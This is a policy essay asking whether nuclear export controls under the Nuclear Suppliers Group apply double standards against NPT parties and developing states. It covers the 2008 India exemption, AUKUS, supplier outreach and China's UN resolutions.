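The NPT's best-known inequality is its distinction between the five nuclear-weapon states and everyone else, which the other parties accepted when they joined. Suppliers who exempt the five from comprehensive safeguards are following that distinction, so the exemption is not a double standard in this sense.

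Treaty membership is also a recognised ground for a supplier to favour one state over another. Article IV gives rights to "all the Parties", and in 1995 the parties agreed on preferential treatment for non-nuclear-weapon states that had joined. Nothing in the treaty supports favouring a state outside it over a party.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them, but the treaty counts all three as non-nuclear-weapon states because none exploded a device before 1967. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) uses the same classification, so its condition of supply for non-nuclear-weapon states applies to India just as it does to Egypt or Indonesia.

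### The complaint before 1992

Until 1992, a state outside the treaty could buy a reactor with safeguards on that purchase alone, while a party to the treaty that bought the same reactor had to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities. According to the UN Secretariat, the suppliers who wrote the first trigger list thought safeguards on whole facilities would be enough to hinder diversion.

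Developing states complained that suppliers made too little distinction between parties and non-parties to the NPT. The complaint was accurate, but it was about suppliers treating different cases alike. Suppliers required both kinds of buyer to accept safeguards on the goods. Parties faced more inspection because of a promise they had made under Article III, which non-parties had not made.

The complaint identifies a true double standard only on the stricter reading of Article III.2, which holds that the treaty had always required comprehensive safeguards in the buying state. On that reading, suppliers were excusing states outside the treaty from a condition it imposed on every sale. The NSG mostly removed the problem in 1992–93 by making comprehensive safeguards a condition of supply, but it allowed exceptions for existing contracts and safety. NTI notes that Russia and China kept honouring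 old contracts with India and Pakistan, and that Russia also sold India fuel on safety grounds.

### Strict rules for outsiders, open trade for parties

The non-aligned parties want suppliers to be stricter with states outside the treaty and more generous with those inside it. *Safeguards* (2025), a Non-Aligned Movement working paper for a preparatory meeting, calls on suppliers not to impose "any restrictions or limitations" on nuclear transfers to parties with comprehensive safeguards. It also calls for any nuclear cooperation with states outside the treaty to be conditional on strict adherence to the treaty and to comprehensive safeguards.

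One principle supports both demands: a state should be able to buy nuclear goods if, and only if, it has joined the treaty and accepted comprehensive safeguards. The states proposing this principle already meet its test, so their demands may look self-serving, but that does not make the principle inconsistent.

But one half of the principle is stronger than the other. The parties themselves agreed in 1995 that new supply should require comprehensive safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, so there is good support for treating these conditions as necessary. The case for treating them as sufficient is weaker, because Iraq met both while running a secret weapons programme. A supplier can therefore accept the movement's demand about outsiders and reject its demand about parties without contradicting itself. The NSG did roughly this between 1993 and 2008.

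The demand about outsiders also amounts to a ban on nuclear trade with every state that stays out of the treaty, since a state that adheres to it is no longer an outsider. Article III.2 does not ban all such trade.

### The 2008 exemption for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to open civil nuclear trade between their countries. India had nuclear weapons and would not open its whole programme to inspectors, so the NSG's comprehensive safeguards condition blocked the trade. The United States asked the group to waive the condition.

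The group agreed in Vienna on 6 September 2008 to waive its comprehensive safeguards condition for trigger-list exports to India. The decision, which the IAEA circulated as *INFCIRC/734*, also waives two corresponding paragraphs of the dual-use guidelines. The goods must be for peaceful purposes and for civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, and the group's other conditions still apply, including restraint on enrichment and reprocessing. Participants must tell one another about certain transfers they approve.

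The decision lists seven steps that India had "voluntarily taken":

1. It would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones in phases and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA.
2. It had negotiated a safeguards agreement for the civilian facilities, which the IAEA's board approved on 1 August 2008.
3. It would sign an Additional Protocol covering those facilities.
4. It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it.
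5. It was setting up a national export control system.
6. It would bring its control lists into line with the NSG's and follow the group's guidelines.
7. It would continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to stop the production of fissile material for weapons.

The table compares India's position with that of a non-nuclear-weapon state in good standing.

| Subject | Treaty party | India after the exemption |
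|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Has renounced them | Keeps them |
| Nuclear tests | May not conduct any | Observes a voluntary moratorium |
| Inspection | Covers all its peaceful nuclear activities | Covers the civilian facilities that India declares |
| Reactors and fuel from NSG participants | May buy them, if the supplier is satisfied | May buy them for inspected civilian facilities, if the supplier is satisfied |
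| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Must meet the 2011 criteria | Cannot meet the 2011 criteria without joining the NPT |
| Changes to the NSG guidelines | Has no promise of consultation | The group's chair is to consult India |

The consultation in the last row has attracted less attention than the reactors, but it matters to states that complain of having no say. Under the decision, the chair is asked to consult India about proposed amendments so that India can put them into effect. Egypt and Indonesia, which agreed under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, have no comparable promise.

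Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance to an exemption for India, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They wanted trade to end if India conducted another nuclear test, and a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India insisted on a "clean" exemption, without such conditions. Members proposed more than 50 amendments at a first meeting in August, but the Carnegie Endowment (2008) counted only a dozen changes in the text the group adopted by consensus, and called them superficial.

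The September meeting ran into a third day. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, made at least two dozen calls in two days, according to the press report *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*. That report lists Austria, China and New Zealand as the main holdouts, while the Arms Control Association lists Ireland instead of China. The arms control analyst Lewis (2008) wrote that China had apparently tried to block the waiver privately until Bush appealed directly to President Hu Jintao. On 5 September Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, restated the testing moratorium, which gave the remaining objectors a reason they could cite for agreeing. One diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" followed the decision and that many delegations felt the Americans had pressed them into it.

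Belarus and South Africa, the two countries in the group that were also full members of the Non-Aligned Movement, could have stopped the decision. The reported leaders of the resistance were mostly European and included neither country.

The compromise left the consequences of a test unclear. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. The decision itself provides only for a meeting if a participant thinks circumstances require one. The group works by consensus, so a single government could block a decision to end the trade. American law requires US trade to stop after a test unless the president intervenes, but it does not stop Russia or France from selling.

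Speaking for the non-aligned parties at a preparatory meeting in May 2009, Cuba expressed great concern about a recent nuclear cooperation agreement with a state outside the treaty, which it did not name. It objected that the agreement would allow transfers to facilities without safeguards, in violation of Article III.2 and the principles adopted in 1995 (United Nations, *Summary record of the 1st meeting*, 2009).

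The NSG's decision limits exports to facilities under safeguards, so the complaint about Article III.2 holds only on the stricter reading of the article. The complaint about the 1995 principles is much stronger. India offered neither comprehensive safeguards nor a binding promise to give up nuclear weapons, and the governments that exempted it had accepted those principles.

The exemption has so far helped India's fuel supply more than Western reactor sales. France and Russia had already negotiated preliminary agreements with India when the group decided to exempt it. India has since imported uranium from several countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada, and Russia has been building more reactors at Kudankulam. American and French companies also expected large orders, but none had begun building a power reactor in India by 2025. One obstacle was an Indian law of August 2010 that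 could make suppliers pay for an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* reports that many observers thought the law inconsistent with the international liability convention that India signed that October.

### Does wider inspection justify the exemption?

The main defence of the exemption is that it put more of India's facilities under inspection. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Concerns as US-India Nuclear Deal Goes Through* (2008) reports that the safeguards agreement would give inspectors access to 14 of India's 22 existing or planned reactors by 2014. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the agreement satisfied India's needs while "maintaining all of the Agency's legal requirements". Without the exemption, India would have had little reason to open these reactors to inspectors, since it had been under export restrictions for more than thirty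 years.

Opening 14 of India's 22 reactors to inspection is a real gain, but a smaller one than it appears. India chose which reactors to declare, and it kept the other eight for military purposes. A few of the 14 were already under inspection because foreign suppliers had helped to build them. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, raised the possibility that imported fuel would let India make more plutonium for weapons without generating less electricity. Even if inspectors confirmed that none of the foreign uranium went into a bomb, the imports could still help the weapons programme by freeing Indian uranium for it.

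Even if the exemption was good policy on balance, it was a double standard. The NSG had a general rule for non-nuclear-weapon states, with exceptions for safety and for old contracts. It excused India on other grounds, such as its energy needs and voluntary steps, without turning these into criteria that Pakistan or Israel could also try to meet. The defence that the deal widened inspection explains why suppliers wanted a deal with India, but not why they offered it to India alone.

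Defenders of India's exemption can fairly reply that no treaty party lost access to a reactor because of it, since parties could already buy what India was now allowed to buy. But they did lose the advantage over outsiders that the 1992–93 condition had given them in return for their commitments. Singh welcomed the decision as the end of "the technology denial regime". Other non-aligned governments might have used that phrase for themselves, but India got this result by staying outside the treaty that they had joined.

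The group partly corrected the imbalance in 2011, when it made NPT membership one of the criteria for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. Indian media and opposition parties attacked this as a reversal of the 2008 exemption, according to World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*. The new criterion favoured treaty members over non-members, a distinction the treaty does support.

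### China's reactors in Pakistan

In July 2008 Pakistan's ambassador in Vienna warned that the safeguards agreement for India would likely set a precedent for other nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. By October, Pakistan had announced that China would help it build two more nuclear power plants. BASIC's *Getting to Zero Update* describes this as a response to the Indian deal.

China joined the NSG in 2004 and has defended its reactor sales to Pakistan as part of cooperation the two countries agreed before then. It finished the two plants at Chashma, built two larger reactors near Karachi, and at the end of 2024 began another at Chashma, which was still under construction in 2026. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan's military programme is not.

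China's defence relies on a recognised exception for prior contracts, but it does not fit the facts well. The guidelines exempt agreements made by 3 April 1992. Even if a later member could count from the date it joined, China would need an agreement from before 2004 that covered every reactor it has started since. The United States at least asked the group to change its rule for India, whereas China relied on an exception that seems too narrow for what it sold, and it has not answered the charge.

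### Israel

The non-aligned parties complain about Israel more often than about any other state outside the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Working Paper Presented by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties* (2010) asks all parties to ban all nuclear cooperation with Israel until it joins the treaty and accepts comprehensive safeguards, and to disclose what they know about Israel's nuclear capabilities and earlier transfers to it.

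The complaint about Israel is weak as an objection to current export rules. Israel has no exemption like India's, and the comprehensive safeguards condition applies to it in full. Older transfers may have helped its weapons programme, but they are not evidence that suppliers apply today's rule unequally.

Many non-aligned states have a broader complaint. While Egypt chaired the movement, its UN ambassador, Maged Abdelaziz, accused the major nuclear powers of giving India, Israel and Pakistan a free pass to produce nuclear weapons, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported. Suppliers can correctly answer that a treaty binds only the states that join it, but this does not explain why some governments press much harder on Iran's programme than on Israel's arsenal. Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement is a recognised reason for treating it differently on supply, but a weaker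 reason for protecting Israel from criticism.

The dispute had not eased by 2026. Israel remains outside the treaty, and the United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over plans for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Arms Control Today reports that at the 2026 conference, Iran and others protested that two nuclear-armed states, Israel and the United States, had attacked the safeguarded facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

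The movement's papers are selective too. The 2010 paper names Israel repeatedly but does not name India, though the NSG had exempted India less than two years earlier. The non-aligned parties can partly justify their focus on Israel, because a 1995 resolution on the Middle East was part of the bargain that extended the treaty indefinitely. But the resolution does not explain their silence about India, which may be due to India's place in the movement.

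### India and Pakistan apply to join the club

In 2016 India and Pakistan sought to join the NSG. The group considers several factors for membership, including full compliance with the NPT or an equivalent treaty, but does not strictly require them, so it could admit a state outside the NPT if all its participants agreed. The United States has supported full Indian membership since 2010, and President Joe Biden repeated that support in September 2021.

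China led the opposition to India's membership at the Nuclear Suppliers Group's June 2016 meeting in Seoul. That November it asked for a non-discriminatory solution for all states outside the NPT, and in January 2019 it insisted that India sign the treaty before joining. Other members probably opposed India's bid too. The Express Tribune's *The NSG after Seoul* lists Ireland, New Zealand, Austria, Switzerland, Mexico, South Africa and Brazil among the doubters, though the newspaper is Pakistani and the article is hostile to the bid. Neither India nor Pakistan, which had also applied, was among the group's 48 participants in 2026.

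The group would be applying a double standard if it admitted India by name and kept Pakistan out. Refusing both treats them alike, and the group has a recognised reason for doing so. The Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011) argues for criteria that would apply to any state outside the NPT. Such criteria could settle the unfairness between India and Pakistan, as long as nobody wrote them to fit one applicant. They would not satisfy non-aligned parties to the treaty, because a state that refused to sign it would gain a veto over export rules for states that did.

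China's own position is awkward because it treats NPT membership as essential for joining the group that writes the rules, but not for buying Chinese reactors.

### Submarines for Australia

In September 2021 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership under which Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objects that the arrangement would be the first transfer of naval reactors and weapons-grade uranium from nuclear-weapon states to a non-nuclear-weapon state. Australia is an NPT party in good standing, so this complaint concerns unequal treatment among parties. China also argues that the IAEA cannot effectively safeguard the material under its current system.

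Naval fuel is especially hard to safeguard because inspectors cannot easily visit a submarine at sea. Article 14 of the standard comprehensive safeguards agreement lets a state remove material from normal safeguards while using it for a military purpose that the NPT does not forbid, such as propulsion. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna argues that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that Article 14 provides for it. In *Charting the Course*, Darwish (2024) likewise answers critics who call the provision a loophole that undermines the non-proliferation regime.

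Critics cannot easily argue that this breaches Article IV. The article protects nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes", and a warship's reactor is a military use even if the ship carries no nuclear weapons. Article IV therefore does not entitle Australia to the submarines or Indonesia to the same offer.

The complaint is better understood as one about consistency. For decades suppliers have told developing states that enrichment technology is too dangerous to sell because it can yield weapons-grade uranium. *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation* (Rauf 2026) puts the enrichment of the kind of fuel used in AUKUS submarines at 93 to 97.3 per cent, while the London guidelines asked the buyer of an enrichment plant not to go above 20 per cent without consent. The AUKUS partners answer that Australia will receive sealed reactors and will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel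 itself. This difference is relevant because a sealed reactor does not give its owner the means to make more fuel. The inspection arrangement still matters because a state could open the reactor and take the uranium.

Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating that arrangement on 11 June 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission's statement to the agency's board. Other states want to use the same provision. Brazil is developing a nuclear submarine, and in late 2025 South Korea became the third non-nuclear-weapon state to seek one. In July 2024, Indonesia organised a discussion between the IAEA and states that had submitted papers on naval propulsion (Delaflora Cassol and Revill, 2025).

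The defenders have a sound legal answer, since Article 14 is open to any state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. They cannot yet fully answer the charge of unequal treatment, because that depends on whether the IAEA holds Brazil to the same inspection terms as Australia and whether the AUKUS governments support that. If those governments demand stricter terms from a non-aligned party with an equally good record, only because it is not an ally, they will be applying a double standard. The treaty recognises compliance as a reason for trusting one state more than another, but it does not mention alliances.

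## The demand for a say in the rules, and what it obtained

Buyers may object that they had no part in writing an export rule, a charge of exclusion, even if the rule complies with Article IV and applies equally to all of them. According to the UN Secretariat, developing states argued that suppliers should not set export rules in informal groups outside the treaty's own machinery or, more importantly, without the recipients.

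The two sides agree on most of the facts. Alec Baer, a Swiss former chairman of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, described its first meeting, held in London in April 1975, in *2nd NSG International Seminar on the Role of Export Controls*, the papers of a 1999 conference in New York. France and the Soviet Union asked for strict secrecy. France did not want its public to see it moving closer to the NPT, and the Soviet Union feared losing prestige in the Third World. Nobody took minutes. The New York Times reported on the group two months later.

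Other exporters were the first to complain about being left out. The Netherlands ran the enrichment company Urenco with West Germany and Britain, both members of the London group, and the Dutch saw that the group's decisions on sensitive technology would bind them without giving them a say. The group admitted them in 1976, along with Belgium, Italy, Sweden and three Soviet allies. Claude Zangger, who chaired the older committee, also protested, and his country, Switzerland, became the fifteenth member in 1977. Developing states later made much the same objection as the Dutch, but most of them had nothing to export. Cyrus Nasseri, an Iranian diplomat, said at the 1999 seminar that not everyone could get an entry ticket by complaining.

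Sellers do not usually let customers vote on the terms of sale, so exclusion alone is a weak grievance. It becomes stronger when nearly all the sellers agree on the same terms, because a buyer who dislikes them has few other places to buy. Nasseri said that outsiders increasingly saw the group as "a self-appointed body for NPT compliance". Richard Stratford, who led the American delegation to the group, had told the same seminar earlier that each government makes its own decision on each export. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection that outsiders have no say in writing the rules those governments apply.

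### The suppliers' answer

The suppliers' best defence is practical. The group updates its control lists every year, which requires engineers, licensing officers and information about attempted smuggling. Maletta and colleagues argue that a body open to all UN members would presumably also decide by consensus, and would find it even harder to assess new technology and act in time. If it gave up consensus, governments would apply the voluntary rules less uniformly. If each government kept its own list, the work would strain even the best-equipped authorities.

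Suppliers also present the lists as a service to everyone. The group publishes them with a short explanation of each change, and any government may copy them. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required all states to control materials related to nuclear weapons, and a growing number do so by adopting the group's lists. In 2015 the group's chair reported that 79 UN member states had nuclear control lists and that 15 of the states the group advised had fully aligned their systems with its guidelines.

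This answer is good for the technical lists but weaker for the conditions of supply. Whether a buyer should need an Additional Protocol is a political question that does not change with each year's technology, so a larger body could debate it. The group is also not always quick. It took seven years to agree on its enrichment rules, and since 2022 its members have several times failed to agree even on a public statement after their annual meeting.

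Even if the lists are a service, each government that copies them from outside the group enforces rules it did not help to write. Baer defended the group but found it "absurd" that a state could follow the guidelines without automatically becoming a member.

*Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) reports that the non-aligned states made a counter-proposal in 1995. They called for an ad hoc committee to write criteria and procedures for exports to non-nuclear-weapon states and to agree on a trigger list. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, presided over that year's conference. The proposal would have given the larger forum both tasks, including the trigger list, a technical task for which the suppliers' objection is strongest. A narrower proposal, in which all the parties set the conditions of supply and a smaller group of experts maintained the lists, would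 have been harder to dismiss on practical grounds.

### The Committee on Assurances of Supply

Buyers and sellers had already tried to write common principles. In June 1980 the IAEA's governing board set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply, whose early work the agency described in the United Nations' *Preparation of the Conference* (1982). The committee was to advise on the agency's own role and on how to make supplies of nuclear material, equipment, technology and fuel services more predictable over the long term, "in accordance with mutually acceptable considerations of non-proliferation". About fifty states took part and agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus.

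The committee set up two working groups, both open to any member. One combined proposals for principles of nuclear cooperation into a single draft. The other considered emergency and back-up mechanisms for states whose normal supply failed, working from a Yugoslav paper that outlined one. The committee also planned to discuss "revision mechanisms". If this meant procedures for changing supply agreements, it was important to developing states because they had complained in 1980 that suppliers were forcing them to renegotiate contracts.

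After its fifth session, in April 1982, the committee reported substantial progress and saw good prospects for a consensus text on principles. Members had found widely acceptable wording on several disputed points, but their acceptance of each point depended on agreement on the whole document. The committee's officers discussed sending results to the board by the spring of 1983.

By 1995, according to the UN Secretariat, the committee still existed but was "no longer active". The Secretariat mentions no agreed principles and does not explain why the work stopped. Agreement was probably difficult because the mandate called for secure supply on mutually acceptable non-proliferation terms, and the two sides disagreed about those terms. Suppliers could also wait, since their own guidelines stayed in place without an agreement. Many countries also became less interested in nuclear power during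 the 1980s, which would have made the question less urgent for buyers.

The committee's failure gives some support to the suppliers' doubts about a universal forum. But the number of participants cannot fully explain it, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 and also decides by consensus. The group's members mostly accepted its purpose before joining, whereas the committee's members disagreed about whether the existing controls were justified.

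### Transparency after 1995

The parties did not set up the committee that the non-aligned states proposed at the 1995 conference. Near the end of the conference, Iran asked delegates to express "regret" over "unilaterally enforced restrictive measures", a reference to the suppliers' controls. This prevented the committee on peaceful uses from submitting an agreed report, but Iran withdrew the request by the final day.

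The objectors did obtain paragraph 17 of the principles that accompanied the treaty's extension, which called for transparency in nuclear export controls through dialogue and cooperation among all interested parties to the treaty. The gain was modest, but it was secure because the conference as a whole adopted the paragraph. It gave recipients a claim to information and discussion but no part in the decisions, so suppliers could comply without changing any rule.

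The group responded by holding a seminar in Vienna in 1997 and the one in New York in April 1999. It invited every UN member state to the second seminar and gave special support to participants from developing countries. Critics spoke there too. Miguel Marín-Bosch, a Mexican ambassador, said that export controls applied in isolation from wider security concerns looked like "an exercise in technology denial". Nasseri proposed a long list of reforms. The table compares some of them with the position Maletta and colleagues describe in 2025.

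| Nasseri's request in 1999 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Regular seminars, with cooperation to follow | The group held joint outreach events occasionally until 2014 and was reviving them |
| Details of exports granted, restricted or refused | The group publishes no data on approvals or refusals |
| Observer seats for interested NPT parties | The permanent observers are the European Commission and the Zangger Committee |
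| No use of consensus to block new members | The group still takes all its decisions by consensus |
| Full access to nuclear technology for any party with an Additional Protocol | Since 2011 the protocol has been a condition for buying sensitive technology, but it does not guarantee a sale |

Nasseri made the most progress on the request that was easiest for suppliers to grant. Some of the others were hard to grant, because publishing every refusal could show a smuggler which purchases had attracted attention, and confidential licence applications contain commercial secrets. Nasseri also asked suppliers to explain each refusal privately to the government concerned, and those reasons do not apply to that request.

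Baer understood the aims of the group's outreach as publicising the group and recruiting members. Outsiders could learn about the rules and adopt them, but the programme did not invite them to change the rules. By Baer's account, the group had contacted more than thirty countries by 1999. Four had joined, six were preparing to follow the guidelines, and eighteen were well disposed but did not think the matter affected them yet. One was divided, and another, an exporter, did not want to require comprehensive safeguards of its customers. In 2025, Maletta and colleagues were still recommending that the group create opportunities for "substantive input from non-participants".

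### Critics who became members

Some developing states gained a real say by joining the group, beginning with Argentina, South Africa and Brazil in the mid-1990s. Marín-Bosch observed in 1999 that the members included countries that had condemned export controls about a decade earlier. Stratford cited the same admissions as evidence that the group was "not a closed club".

Argentina gained a say in the group's later rules by joining it, but it was already a supplier, having sold research reactors to Peru and Algeria. According to Pedro Villagra-Delgado, the Argentine official who spoke at the seminar, it had also written the group's existing guidelines into its own law in 1992, two years before it became a member. A country that only wants to buy a reactor has no comparable way to gain a say.

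Nasseri thought these admissions had weakened the opposition. The states with advanced nuclear industries had been the most vocal in demanding access, and when they joined the suppliers, the other developing states were left "in a total vacuum". This is plausible, but a former critic can also help the movement from inside the group. A member can block a rule, and Brazil, Argentina and South Africa used that power to soften the enrichment criteria of 2011. Pretorius describes a sense that South Africa represents the Non-Aligned Movement in the group and has to justify itself to other members when it departs from the movement's positions. This is probably the most influence the movement has had over the rules, but it depends on one or two governments that also have commercial interests.

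### China's resolutions in the General Assembly

Developing states have also taken their case to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote and suppliers are a minority. Marín-Bosch cited a resolution from the Assembly's 1998 session that urged states to negotiate universally acceptable guidelines for trade in dual-use goods. Of the 33 Nuclear Suppliers Group members that then belonged to the United Nations, 26 voted against it.

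China revived the subject in 2021 with a resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses, and the Assembly has now adopted four versions. These combine the promises of access in the NPT and in the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, all of which include the phrase "fullest possible exchange". Maletta and colleagues give the votes and compare the wording of the first three.

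| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main wording or request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | Undue restrictions "persist"; the secretary-general should collect states' views |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | Control arrangements should be "open to participation by all states" |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | Undue restrictions are "increasing"; arrangements should be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |

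Votes in favour of the resolution rose by 27 between 2021 and 2024, as 19 more states took part in the vote and eight fewer abstained. The number of votes against did not fall. China had campaigned hard for the additional votes in favour. In September 2024, for example, it and 53 African countries issued a joint declaration committing them all to support the resolution.

As support grew, the criticism became harsher but the demands shrank. The 2024 text condemns "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and objects to the use of non-proliferation arrangements to impose them, but it drops the demand that every state be able to join. In 2022 China also wanted the Assembly to consider a universal framework for export controls and set up an expert or working group. By 2024 its position paper asked only that developing countries be able to take part in making the relevant rules.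 The resolution itself encouraged states to formulate guiding principles "as appropriate". The smaller demands may have made the text easier to support, but they also reduced what supporters could obtain from it.

Among members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa voted in favour all three times, and Brazil joined them in 2024 after abstaining in 2022. Mexico abstained, and Argentina went from abstaining in 2022 to voting against in 2024. Of the states that follow the group's guidelines without belonging to it, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates voted in favour each time, and India abstained. The dispute therefore also divides the suppliers, although a yes vote is easy to cast because a General Assembly resolution does not oblige anyone to change an export rule.

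According to Maletta and colleagues, several states and commentators regard the resolutions mainly as an attempt by China to discredit the controls that the United States and its partners have placed on semiconductors, chip-making equipment and quantum computers. China has a seat and a veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it is unlikely to be shut out of decisions on nuclear rules, and it has much more to gain from weakening the chip controls. American officials justify those controls by pointing to China's military use of civilian technology, but some have also spoken of staying ahead in key technologies, which helps China to present the controls as economic rivalry.

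Many other states had their own reasons for agreeing with China. When the secretary-general collected views in 2022, Egypt objected to making an Additional Protocol a condition of cooperation, and Saudi Arabia objected to agreements outside the NPT that obstruct developing countries' access to technology. Cuba and Iran used the resolutions to attack sanctions. Disputes over sharing vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic had added to complaints under the biological weapons treaty. China combined these grievances in one text, so it is hard to tell from a government's vote for it which of them that government cares about, or whether it wants to change the nuclear rules at all.

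China submitted a fourth text in autumn 2026. The Assembly's disarmament committee adopted it by vote on 31 October, Beijing time, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary says the text calls for a stronger UN role and urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. Suppliers could accept the request about restrictions without changing anything, because they deny that theirs conflict with those obligations.

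The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 4 December, Beijing time, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (万 and 曹, 2026, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the majority large but gave no figures. He introduced the subject by citing the rapid development of AI and the widening technology gap between North and South, and said that efforts to build a technological "iron curtain" had no popular support. His remarks fit the critics' view of what China wants from the resolutions.

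### What the objectors withheld

The non-aligned states could also withhold things suppliers wanted, starting with recognition. Nasseri said in 1999 that the treaty's members had so far objected to any reference in their documents that would acknowledge the Nuclear Suppliers Group's activities. The 2010 review conference encouraged states to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" for their export controls. Suppliers and a growing number of other states take this to mean the group's guidelines, but the text does not name them.

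The Additional Protocol mattered more in practice. Some suppliers, particularly a caucus called the Vienna Group of Ten, regularly argue that it should be a precondition for new nuclear supply, but the non-aligned states have refused to accept it as a universal standard.

Non-aligned governments object mainly to being required to conclude an additional protocol with the IAEA, though many have concluded one. At the 2010 review conference, South Africa's representative, Abdul Minty, called the protocol "an indispensable instrument" but insisted that it was voluntary. Pretorius explains that the movement sees the demand for it as part of a wider effort to keep enrichment and reprocessing in the hands of states that already have them. Pretorius considers this a realistic conclusion given American diplomacy since 2004.

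Nasseri's proposal to guarantee full access to parties with a protocol would have let inspectors see more in exchange for giving buyers certainty. Suppliers had good reason to hesitate, since even a state that has accepted wider inspection might later misuse an enrichment plant. But by making the protocol a condition without promising anything in return, they gave the states that distrusted them little reason to change their minds.

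The movement also resisted schemes in which a country would give up making its own fuel in return for enriched uranium at a reasonable price from an international fuel bank or a multinational plant. President George W. Bush had suggested a similar exchange in 2004. In a statement to the IAEA's board in June 2009, the movement rejected any attempt to discourage a peaceful technology because of its "alleged 'sensitivity'". It insisted that plans for assured supply should not deter states from developing their own fuel cycles.

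The new schemes offered assured fuel supply as a replacement for the right to make fuel, whereas developing states had spent the early 1980s asking in the IAEA committee for both. The difference was commercial as well as legal. South Africa, which mines uranium, declined to join the American-led Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. Its minerals and energy minister, Bulelwa Sonjica, explained in 2007 that exporting uranium only to buy it back refined would conflict with the national policy of processing minerals at home.

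### Leaving the treaty

The strongest protest a party to the NPT can make is to leave it. When the 2026 review conference met, North Korea was still the only party to have declared its withdrawal. Its conflict with the treaty arose from inspections, after the IAEA found discrepancies in its nuclear accounts in 1992, not from a refused export licence. Iran has complained about export controls for decades, but its threats to leave have been over inspections, sanctions and attacks on its nuclear facilities. Neither case shows that export controls can drive a state in good standing out of the treaty.

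It is harder to be sure that no government has ever threatened to leave the treaty over export controls, because a government could have made the threat privately or raised export controls along with other grievances. The best time to make such a threat was 1995, when the treaty's future was undecided. Some non-aligned states opposed extending it indefinitely, but Pretorius reports that they wanted, among other things, firmer deadlines for disarmament. Even Nasseri, who accused suppliers of violating Article IV, proposed a new compliance body within the treaty.

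The critics had good reason to stay in the treaty. Article IV gives its rights to parties, so a state that left would lose the legal basis for its complaint. Buying a reactor would also become harder, because suppliers would suspect the state of wanting a bomb and would still require comprehensive safeguards. India obtained an exemption from that requirement, but only after more than thirty years of restrictions and with American support that few other states could expect.

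## Did the controls cost developing states access?

Developing states claim that the controls deprived them of access, leaving them with fewer reactors, less fuel or poorer equipment than they would have had if suppliers had kept to the treaty's own export rule. Whether a control was lawful or fair doesn't settle this claim, because a lawful and evenly applied control can reduce access and an unfair one may hardly affect it.

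Measuring the loss would require a record of every request for controlled goods, each supplier's answer and how long it took. Even that record would miss the requests that buyers never made. An Egyptian official who knows that the 2011 criteria rule out an enrichment plant has no reason to apply for one, so no refusal is recorded. A low refusal rate can therefore mean that suppliers are generous or that buyers have stopped asking.

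No such record is public. According to Maletta and colleagues, the NSG neither collects nor publishes figures on the licences its participants approve or refuse. Participants could at least count the dual-use refusals they report to one another. Buyers also know what they asked for, but the movement's main papers on peaceful uses cite no refused sales. A government may not want to reveal that a supplier distrusted it, but the side that makes a charge normally has to produce examples.

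### The suppliers' figures

In a 2022 account of its work, which Maletta and colleagues quote, the NSG states that "few NPT parties have been refused" items on its lists. It adds that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. If this is accurate, it seriously weakens the charge, because most such states are outside the treaty. But the group is defending itself and gives no numbers. Even a few refusals can also do a lot of damage if a project depends on the withheld part.

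According to EU figures, member states refused 813 licences for dual-use exports in 2022. The refused exports were equal to 0.04 per cent of the value of all goods the EU sold to the rest of the world. The EU exports goods worth more than two trillion euros a year, so the refusals came to roughly a billion euros. The percentage understates their significance because most EU exports need no licence.

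The larger problem for the nuclear question is that the EU does not break down its refusals by type of item. Its dual-use list also covers chemicals, missile parts and electronics, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have raised the 2022 total. The 813 refusals could include hundreds for nuclear items bound for developing countries, or almost none.

One supplier, France, has conceded that the rules might be too strict in places. In a 2004 working paper, it argued that the right to peaceful technology covers only non-sensitive items, and suggested reviewing the NSG's rules to avoid "unduly stringent" ones on those items. France did not say that anyone had lost a sale, but a founding member is unlikely to have raised the point if it thought the complaint baseless.

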